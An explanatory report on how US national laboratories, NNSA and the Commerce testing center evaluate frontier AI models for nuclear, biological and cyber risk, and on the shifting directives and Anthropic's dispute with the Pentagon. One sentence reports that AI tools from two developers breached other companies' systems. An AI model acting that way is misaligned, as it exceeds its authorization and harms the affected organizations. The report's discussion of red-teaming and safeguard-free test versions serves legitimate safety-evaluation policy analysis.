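# Testing frontier AI models at classified US national laboratories

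## Why AI developers test nuclear and biological risks with government laboratories

Since 2024, nuclear specialists in the US government have tested commercial AI systems to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A government laboratory has also worked with an AI company on a similar question in biology. The systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main examples are Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Some of the testing happens inside classified computer systems.

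AI developers involve the government because they cannot fully judge their models' answers about nuclear weapons themselves. A company can ask its own model how to build a bomb, but someone has to compare the answer with how bombs are really built to know whether it is dangerous or merely sounds convincing. The people who can make that comparison work for the government or its laboratories, and the law forbids them to tell the company what they know. Hiring a retired weapons designer does not solve this, because the duty of secrecy continues after retirement.

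OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document for its o1 model, shows what a company can and cannot test without government help. Nine nuclear and radiological experts held 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They rated 32 of the conversations low risk and 10 medium risk, including four that were first rated high and then lowered after further review. A nuclear security fellow at MIT also wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions, and o1 scored 70% on the set that required expert knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But it had used no classified information, so it could not properly assess certain steps in weapons development, and it said a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy".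 Scores on unclassified questions, whether good or bad, are weak evidence about the steps those questions cannot cover.

Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on a government partner instead, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The partner shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, so the company learns the conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

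A developer can also hire a private firm. Amazon hired Nemesys Insights to red-team its Nova models, beginning with how non-state actors might acquire or use illicit nuclear and radiological material (Amazon, 2025). That subject is probably easier to study in the open than weapon design, which may be one reason the work began there.

### The department and its laboratories

The government partner is the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons as well as energy research. It inherited the weapons role from the Manhattan Project of the Second World War. DOE owns 17 national laboratories, most of which do largely open science. Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials.

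Three of the laboratories belong to NNSA. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico, engineers most of the weapons' non-nuclear parts. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, NNSA leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government. Radiological risk means the harmful use of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The department claims only a coordinating role for chemical and biological threats.

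First, these laboratories give developers access to people who know the answers. Some design weapons, and others study how a foreign state or a terrorist group might try to get one, which is closer to the question an AI company needs answered. When NNSA's work with Anthropic became public in November 2024, the agency's head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation spoke for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

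The laboratories also have extensive computing resources. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) says the department has the world's three fastest supercomputers, as of September 2025, and AI testbeds at seven facilities. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists decades of archived scientific data and the ability to simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at a scale unmatched elsewhere. Most of this is probably unnecessary for testing a finished model. A tester needs a secure machine that can run the model and enough knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer, and the knowledge is harder to find. However, NNSA's own AI models for nonproliferation work are directly relevant to testing. The department's strategy calls them critical for assessing the nuclear risks of "external proprietary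 models".

### What the tests measure

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main methods of testing models for misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An automated assessment is essentially an exam that a computer can administer and often mark. In red-teaming, experts play an adversary and try to get harmful help or behaviour from the model.

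Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the textbook. The direct way to measure uplift is a trial with two groups. To test Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave twenty biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours to plan novel but harmless laboratory work. One group had the model, and the other had only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, though graders did not broadly agree that any plan was likely to succeed.

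A cheaper way is to ask experts to rate the model's help. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts gave a median rating of 2. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0, which suggests that such ratings depend considerably on the rater.

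A weakness of trials is that their results depend on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed. In Anthropic's virology trials, participants had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Those using Opus 4.6 scored lower on average than those using Opus 4.5, but nobody can say how much of the difference is due to having one day less.

Testers also have to decide whether to examine a model with or without its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep it from giving dangerous help. One common filter is a classifier, an AI system that labels content, here as concerning or harmless. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to test what the model is capable of, and therefore what someone could get by breaking through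 the safeguards or stealing the model.

### Classified information and classified venues

The US government sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do. Nuclear-weapons information also has its own legal category, Restricted Data. Officials decide whether to classify most other information, but Restricted Data is classified from its creation and stays so unless the government releases it. The three levels apply to Restricted Data too, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data.

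A classified venue is a facility or computer system approved for secret information, together with the cleared people who work in it. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced one such system, a cloud set up with Amazon Web Services that was the first to receive enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data. Even people with a clearance may see only the information their task requires, a rule called "need to know".

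People who test AI models for nuclear risks have a practical reason to work in a classified venue even when the model contains no secrets. To find out whether a model can get past a difficult step, a tester has to ask about that step, and both a well-aimed question and the tester's reaction to the answer can reveal what the difficulty is. Typing such questions into a public chatbot would put them on a company's servers.

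### Secret nuclear knowledge and published biology

Much nuclear knowledge is public. Universities teach reactor physics, and Anthropic, in its August 2025 account of a nuclear classifier it built with NNSA, points out that the same physics applies to both power reactors and weapons. The law keeps secret the details that separate a rough idea of a weapon from a working one. Developers need the government's help to test for nuclear risk because it has the secret information needed to check a model's answers.

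Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, sees this secrecy as a reason to doubt the whole exercise. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier that stops it from revealing them is moot. She calls Anthropic's promise security theater. Her argument is hard to fault when applied to models reciting secrets, but less convincing when applied to a model that works something out from public physics or helps a user with the engineering and planning around a weapon. Whether a model can get close to a secret by reasoning from published material is an empirical question that only someone who already knows the secret can answer. That is a decent argument for having NNSA run the test, regardless of the classifier's merits.

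In biology, by contrast, journals print laboratory methods and public databases hold the genomes of dangerous viruses. A company can therefore hire virologists who are free to read the model's answers, mark them and explain the marks. Anthropic runs most of its biological tests itself or with outside specialists such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. As a result, the public can see more about the biological tests. The Opus 4.6 system card devotes about a dozen pages to methods and scores in biology, but only one paragraph, with no results, to nuclear and radiological risk.

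AI companies usually lack biology laboratories of their own, and a written test can measure whether someone understands a protocol but not whether they can carry it out. OpenAI (2024) gave this limitation of written tests as a reason for its study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which experts and novices were to perform safe, standard laboratory tasks with a model's help, as proxies for more worrying ones. Los Alamos also noted in its announcement that earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. It is unsettled how much the need for hands-on skill protects the public. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider such tacit knowledge important, but that some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated.

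The case for a government laboratory is weaker in biology than in the nuclear field, because any well-equipped laboratory with good safety oversight could run a bench study on harmless tasks. But government experts have unpublished knowledge about biological threats too. That may be why Anthropic also had government biology specialists examine Opus 4.6 for a week, in what it calls "a national security context".

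### Testing a model and using one

A laboratory can test a commercial model for danger or use it in its own research, and news reports often conflate the two. Real help with a weapons problem makes the model a useful research tool when the user is a cleared physicist, but the same help is a serious problem for the developer when the user is a tester posing as a terrorist.

The best-known example of a laboratory using AI models involves Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. In August 2025, after the move, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning models "to accelerate national security research". The announcement describes a research tool, although someone who hears only that OpenAI's models are on a classified machine at a weapons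 laboratory could easily conclude that the laboratory is checking them for nuclear danger.

The companies and agencies add to the confusion between laboratories using AI models and laboratories testing them for risk. When OpenAI announced its agreement to supply models to the national laboratories, it promised, in a passage on nuclear security, a careful review of use cases and safety consultations from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It then presented the agreement as building on its earlier work with Los Alamos to assess the risks of its models. Reviewing how a laboratory uses a model is a sensible precaution, but it does not measure what a malicious outsider could get from the same model. In another account of its work with the department, OpenAI distinguishes the supercomputer project from the biology evaluations. But the department's AI page covers the use of AI to speed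 up weapons development and the testing of frontier models for nuclear risk within a few paragraphs of each other.

### Known testing arrangements since 2024

The table below covers testing and the safeguards work that grew out of it, but not research use such as Venado. It includes agreements with the AI testing body at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (the "Commerce center"), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. The table omits a newer classified assessment, created by a June 2026 executive order, because it concerns cyber capabilities and gives the National Security Agency the deciding role (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

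It is harder to establish whether an arrangement is still running than when it started. On the president's orders, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology in March 2026, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

| Developer | Laboratory or agency | Subject | Classified? | Start |
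|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | NNSA | Nuclear and radiological red-teaming of Claude | Yes; a top secret environment, according to Axios | Partnership February 2024, red-teaming April 2024 |
| OpenAI | Los Alamos | Biology: a model's help with hands-on laboratory tasks | No classified work announced | Announced July 2024 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Commerce center | National-security risks before public release | Not stated | Agreements August 2024 |
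| Anthropic | NNSA and DOE laboratories | Classifier for nuclear conversations | Partly; NNSA prepared a list of warning signs that it could share with the company | Announced August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Commerce center, with unnamed government partners | Biology red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | By February 2026 |

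## Which agencies are charged with the testing

Most of the arrangements in the table above began as agreements between a company and an agency. Since 2023, presidents have also issued directives ordering agencies to prepare for testing AI models. The directives bind only the agencies, so an agency ordered to test still needs a developer willing to hand over a model. A president can also revoke a predecessor's directives without congressional approval, and President Trump has revoked both of President Biden's directives that dealt with nuclear and biological testing.

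### The 2023 order and the agreement between Energy and Commerce

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Secretary of Energy to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds within 270 days, by late July 2024, and to carry it out as far as the budget allowed. The tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. The order did not require the secretary to test any particular model, but NNSA had already been red-teaming Claude for three months when the deadline arrived. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

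DOE also signed its own memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department in 2024, which the two departments announced on October 30. It allows DOE and its laboratories to lend experts and technical capacity to the Commerce center. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), a main aim was to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. Nuclear risk was not among the main aims listed, probably because DOE did not need Commerce's help with it. The announcement contained no deadlines.

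### The 2024 memorandum

Biden set out a fuller plan on October 24, 2024, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). Trump replaced it in June 2026, but it is still the most detailed public account of which agency should test for which danger.

In section 3.3, Biden divided the testing by subject and by whether it was classified. The Commerce center was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction). It had 180 days to attempt tests of at least two frontier models. DOE was to lead on nuclear risk, even for unclassified work. Other agencies were to add classified tests in their areas of expertise.

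DOE was to act mainly through NNSA, which had 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risk. Biden was specific about what NNSA would need:

- computer systems for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret information about threats
- automated evaluations, with regular updates
- an interface through which people could red-team a model
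- technical and legal means of moving models into these systems quickly and securely, including companies' proprietary models

Within 180 days, DOE also had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA received it "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days did not include any delay in getting the model into a suitable setting. Testers had to evaluate the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Someone who steals a model can also fine-tune it, so testing only the original could underestimate the danger. Within 270 days, and every year after that, DOE had to send the president a report on its findings, any corrective action it recommended and whether its methods were adequate.

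Biden gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Commerce center remained responsible for unclassified cyber tests.

The memorandum gave no agency a comparable lead on classified tests in biology and chemistry. DOE, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Commerce center had 210 days to write a roadmap for such tests, in consultation with the Defense Department. DHS was to supply information about threats and help interpret results. DOE had 270 days to start a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities, by which time NNSA should already have evaluated a model for nuclear risk.

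One reason to go slowly was that the United States has renounced biological weapons, and a secret government project on how well a machine can help plan a biological attack could easily look like a breach of that promise. Biden required the roadmap to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

The Commerce center was also responsible for coordinating the agencies' work. Every agency that tested models had to send it the results within 30 days, subject to the secrecy rules, and the center was the main channel for warning a developer about a serious danger.

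These testing deadlines all fell after Biden left office, the earliest on February 21, 2025. Trump had already rescinded the 2023 order by then, but he left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months. Which deadlines the agencies met is hard to tell, because Biden had asked for reports to the president, not to the public.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, four weeks after the memorandum, the Commerce center announced a group through which the agencies could work together. This was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with the center as its chair. The founding members came from four other departments:

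- Defense, including NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The list includes all three weapons laboratories.

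The taskforce's subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members planned to develop new evaluation methods together and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The growth is hard to measure because NIST does not name the agencies that joined later, and the founding list includes both whole departments and agencies within them.

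That figure also dates from a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum that the taskforce was helping to carry out. The center still has instructions to run evaluations with other agencies, so the taskforce may well still exist, but its members no longer have to share results within 30 days.

### The two directives of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence, and the part on testing models covers only cyber capabilities. Trump gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for benchmarking those capabilities: the Treasury; DHS, acting through CISA; and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through NSA.

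The same departments must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which Biden had put in charge of unclassified cyber testing, has only a consulting role in setting up the process. DOE does not appear in the order, although the three departments may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate".

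A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and they can choose those partners together. The partners might be operators of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days do not necessarily end with a public release. Participation is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

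Because the threshold depends on cyber skill, it would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at biology but poor at hacking. This probably matters little for the largest general-purpose models, since a model that leads in one technical field is usually strong in others, but it matters more for specialized biological models. The Congressional Research Service raises other concerns: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check how the departments dealt with these problems.

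Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ended the division of testing by domain by rescinding NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The agreement between DOE and Commerce probably survived, because it predates NSM-25 and is a contract-like arrangement between the two departments.

NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Where Trump calls for testing, he mostly wants to know whether a model is reliable and secure enough for the government to use, rather than what a terrorist could do with it. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, for example, had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

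Under NSPM-11, DOE must help plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range, develop uses of AI for national security, and form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology from theft and copying. Those partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. The public text contains no instruction to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk, but Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could include one.

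This leaves NNSA's position less certain than it looks. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) says that NNSA leads the testing of AI for nuclear risks for the whole government. But it was published the day after Biden's memorandum as a summary of what he had asked for, so the public order behind that claim is now gone. NNSA can presumably continue testing without it, as it did before the memorandum, but the obligation to test within a fixed time and report every year is no longer public.

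### The Commerce center's names and mandate

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department's US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change very likely followed from Trump's September 29, 2026 order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST revised its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30. By October 28, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was describing the center as "recently renamed", so the name probably changed between September 29 and that date.

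The center's work has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear risk is not listed, and neither is system autonomy, which Biden had included. The center also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and represents US interests in international discussions of standards.

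One example of the unclassified work is DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026 that Scale AI developed with the center. The government chose the subject. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best reached about 67%. Models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. These scores do not directly measure uplift, but the center is also working on how to measure it. In November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

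The center is small for such a broad mandate. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials also told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which, if true, means the official organization chart is no longer complete.

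### Who is responsible for which danger

The table compares Biden's division of the work with the position in public documents since June 2026.

| Domain | Under the 2024 memorandum | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE through NNSA, classified and unclassified | NNSA, by DOE's own account; no public presidential order |
| Cyber | Commerce center for unclassified tests, NSA for classified ones | Commerce center for unclassified tests; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the classified benchmark, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered |
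| Biological and chemical | Commerce center for unclassified tests; DOE, DHS and the center to plan classified ones | Commerce center for unclassified tests; no agency publicly in charge of classified ones |
| System autonomy | Commerce center, unclassified | Not among the center's named examples |
| Risks that cross domains | No lead agency; Commerce center collected all results | No lead agency |

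The largest gap is in classified biological and chemical testing. The government does some biology testing, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, but no public directive makes an agency responsible for testing the next model or another company's.

The difficulty in cyber testing is that several agencies share the work. The Commerce center and NSA can each test the same model, the center openly and NSA in secret. Since the rescission, no public rule has required NSA to tell the center what it finds.

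No agency is clearly in charge of risks that cross domains. If a model helped someone break into a facility's computers and then misuse the nuclear material kept there, NSA's specialists could judge the first step and NNSA's the second, but each could reasonably find its own part unremarkable and miss the danger of the whole. Under Biden's memorandum, the Commerce center would have received both results, but reading two separate reports is a poor substitute for testing the combined plan. TRAINS brings the right specialists together, but its public description does not require them to test such combinations.

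Trump may have created a body with enough authority to assign the testing. In October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is not yet clear whether the force will have any say over testing.

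## What developers and agencies have agreed, and what happens when relations break down

Testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers, which either side can end. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, the only developer publicly known to have a nuclear testing agreement with NNSA.

### The Commerce center's agreements

The Commerce center has announced agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

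The public knows the terms only in outline, from a short announcement. The center may test a model before and after its public release. Testing before release gives the company a chance to fix a problem or hold the model back. Further testing is useful because people build new tools around a released model and find new ways past its safeguards.

Developers "frequently" give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, but NIST did not say which companies had done so or for which tests.

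Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. An NNSA specialist could therefore help examine a Google or xAI model even if NNSA had no agreement with the company. Whether any has done so is not public.

NIST says the agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the center would test the three companies' models in such environments. That is a stronger claim than NIST's, because an agreement can permit classified tests that nobody carries out.

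By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since August 2024, a respectable pace for such a small body. Several of the evaluations may have covered versions of the same model. NIST gave no breakdown by developer, subject or classified setting, so outsiders cannot tell from the total whether any of the evaluations involved nuclear or biological testing in classified venues.

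### What the terms leave open

NIST did not explain who chooses the version of a model that the center tests. Companies train models in stages, and the version they release may differ from the one they handed over weeks earlier. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Red-teaming and uplift trials take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot without safeguards, then used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the areas that mattered. The method is sensible, but a government tester would need access to both versions to repeat it.

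It is also unclear what happens after a bad result. NIST described the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the center can advise a company but cannot make it delay a release. NIST mentioned no minimum period between a model's handover and its release. A test that started two days before a launch would still be a pre-deployment evaluation, but it would be unlikely to affect the launch. The separate cyber process under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, allows up to 30 days.

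The announcement covers information-sharing between companies and the government but not publication. It is unclear whether the center may publish a finding that a company dislikes, or whether the company may advertise a good result as official approval. The cyber tests had a similar gap when the White House finalized them in August. An official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

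Voluntary agreements do not protect companies from political pressure. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A developer that has promised early access to testers in two countries may find that one government wants to decide when the other gets it.

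### Agreements with the Energy Department's laboratories

OpenAI's January 2025 agreement with the national laboratories, which brought its reasoning models to Venado, mostly covers the laboratories' use of the models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft, and the laboratories would use the models for work ranging from basic physics and disease research to protecting the power grid.

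The precautions for nuclear security work were the review of use cases and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Those researchers could be particularly valuable because they can, at least in principle, discuss classified problems that their colleagues may not hear about. But OpenAI described them as advisers on the laboratories' work and did not say that they would receive the results of government tests. It also did not say who makes the final decision if its reviewers object to a use.

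OpenAI also expected the partnership to lead to "broader safety collaborations" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not commit to them. OpenAI had already said it needed DOE's help, but it has not announced a nuclear red-teaming agreement with NNSA.

Anthropic tried to make its arrangement with NNSA a model for others. When it announced the nuclear classifier in August 2025, it said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a "blueprint" that any developer could choose to use to build similar safeguards in partnership with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced such a partnership since. NNSA may have private arrangements, or may see other companies' models through TRAINS, but the publicly known nuclear testing depends on one company's relationship with the government.

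### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute began over how the military could use Claude, not over testing. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. According to a Washington Post account cited by Salem, one argument was about whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

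On February 27, 2026, Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. The Pentagon made the designation official on March 5, effective immediately, as Fortune (2026) reported. The label normally applies to companies connected with foreign adversaries. Hegseth told lawmakers that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

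An order to stop using a model may not forbid testing it. A tester does not rely on the model's answers, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to examine its products. But testing Claude requires running it on a government computer, which a cautious agency lawyer could easily count as using it.

The national laboratories' ordinary use of Claude was also at risk. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that in early March federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using it without risking their government work. FedScoop asked DOE about its plans for phasing Claude out and got no answer.

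### The export-control order and the NSA

In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic announced that it would disable both for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Fable was for general use, and Mythos was for vetted organizations that needed looser safeguards. Export rules can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad, which may be why Anthropic did not simply block foreign addresses.

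The government lifted the restrictions on July 1. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked them to cybersecurity concerns. The Commerce Department had imposed them, according to *The Many Open Questions...* (October 2026), Lawfare's analysis of how the administration controls the release of AI models. Commerce is also the testing center's parent department. No public evidence shows that one of the center's tests prompted the restrictions. But a company deciding how much to show the center now has to consider that the same department can force it to withdraw a product.

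Parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 by June 23, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). Defense One ran the story as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The dispute and the limits may both have contributed, and the cause is harder to isolate because Anthropic had shut down the model earlier that month.

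The NSA still had access to lose almost four months after Trump's order, so the government had not completely cut its ties with Anthropic. The loss came three weeks after Trump had let the NSA director decide which models the new cyber process covers, which was awkward because an agency cannot judge a model well if some of its specialists cannot run it. By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

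Anthropic may well have been one of them. The White House invited the company's representatives to a meeting about the tests on August 4, according to Rozen's source. The invitation came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, which gave the government an urgent reason to talk to both.

### The court rulings and the split within the government

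Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on AI use.

One department can trust a developer as a testing partner while another considers it a security risk. On September 2 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had done what the government asked. The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lutnick's opinion probably matters more for testing, because the Commerce center reports to him.

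The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorized national-security functions. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

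The ruling is about the Pentagon, and NNSA is part of DOE, so it does not directly forbid testing models for nuclear risks. Its reasoning could still make cooperation harder. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association, criticized the decision for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. Developers and nuclear specialists work together partly to decide what a model should refuse. A developer may be more nervous about building in refusals if another department can treat the developer's control over the model's design as a threat. But the Pentagon was worried about authorized military functions, and it is unlikely to object in the same way to stopping a model from helping terrorists build a bomb.

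### Whether NNSA continued to test Claude

No public source establishes whether NNSA continued testing Claude after February 2026. Before the dispute, Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, said that NNSA had been red-teaming "successive Claude models" and giving the company feedback, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. The last firm public information about the relationship is from March, when DOE said it was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses. DOE has not publicly announced the outcome.

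Anthropic's later safety documents do not settle the matter. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still includes a short paragraph about a government partner's testing for nuclear risks. The summary of catastrophic risks in the April card for Mythos Preview covers autonomy and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no nuclear section in its table of contents.

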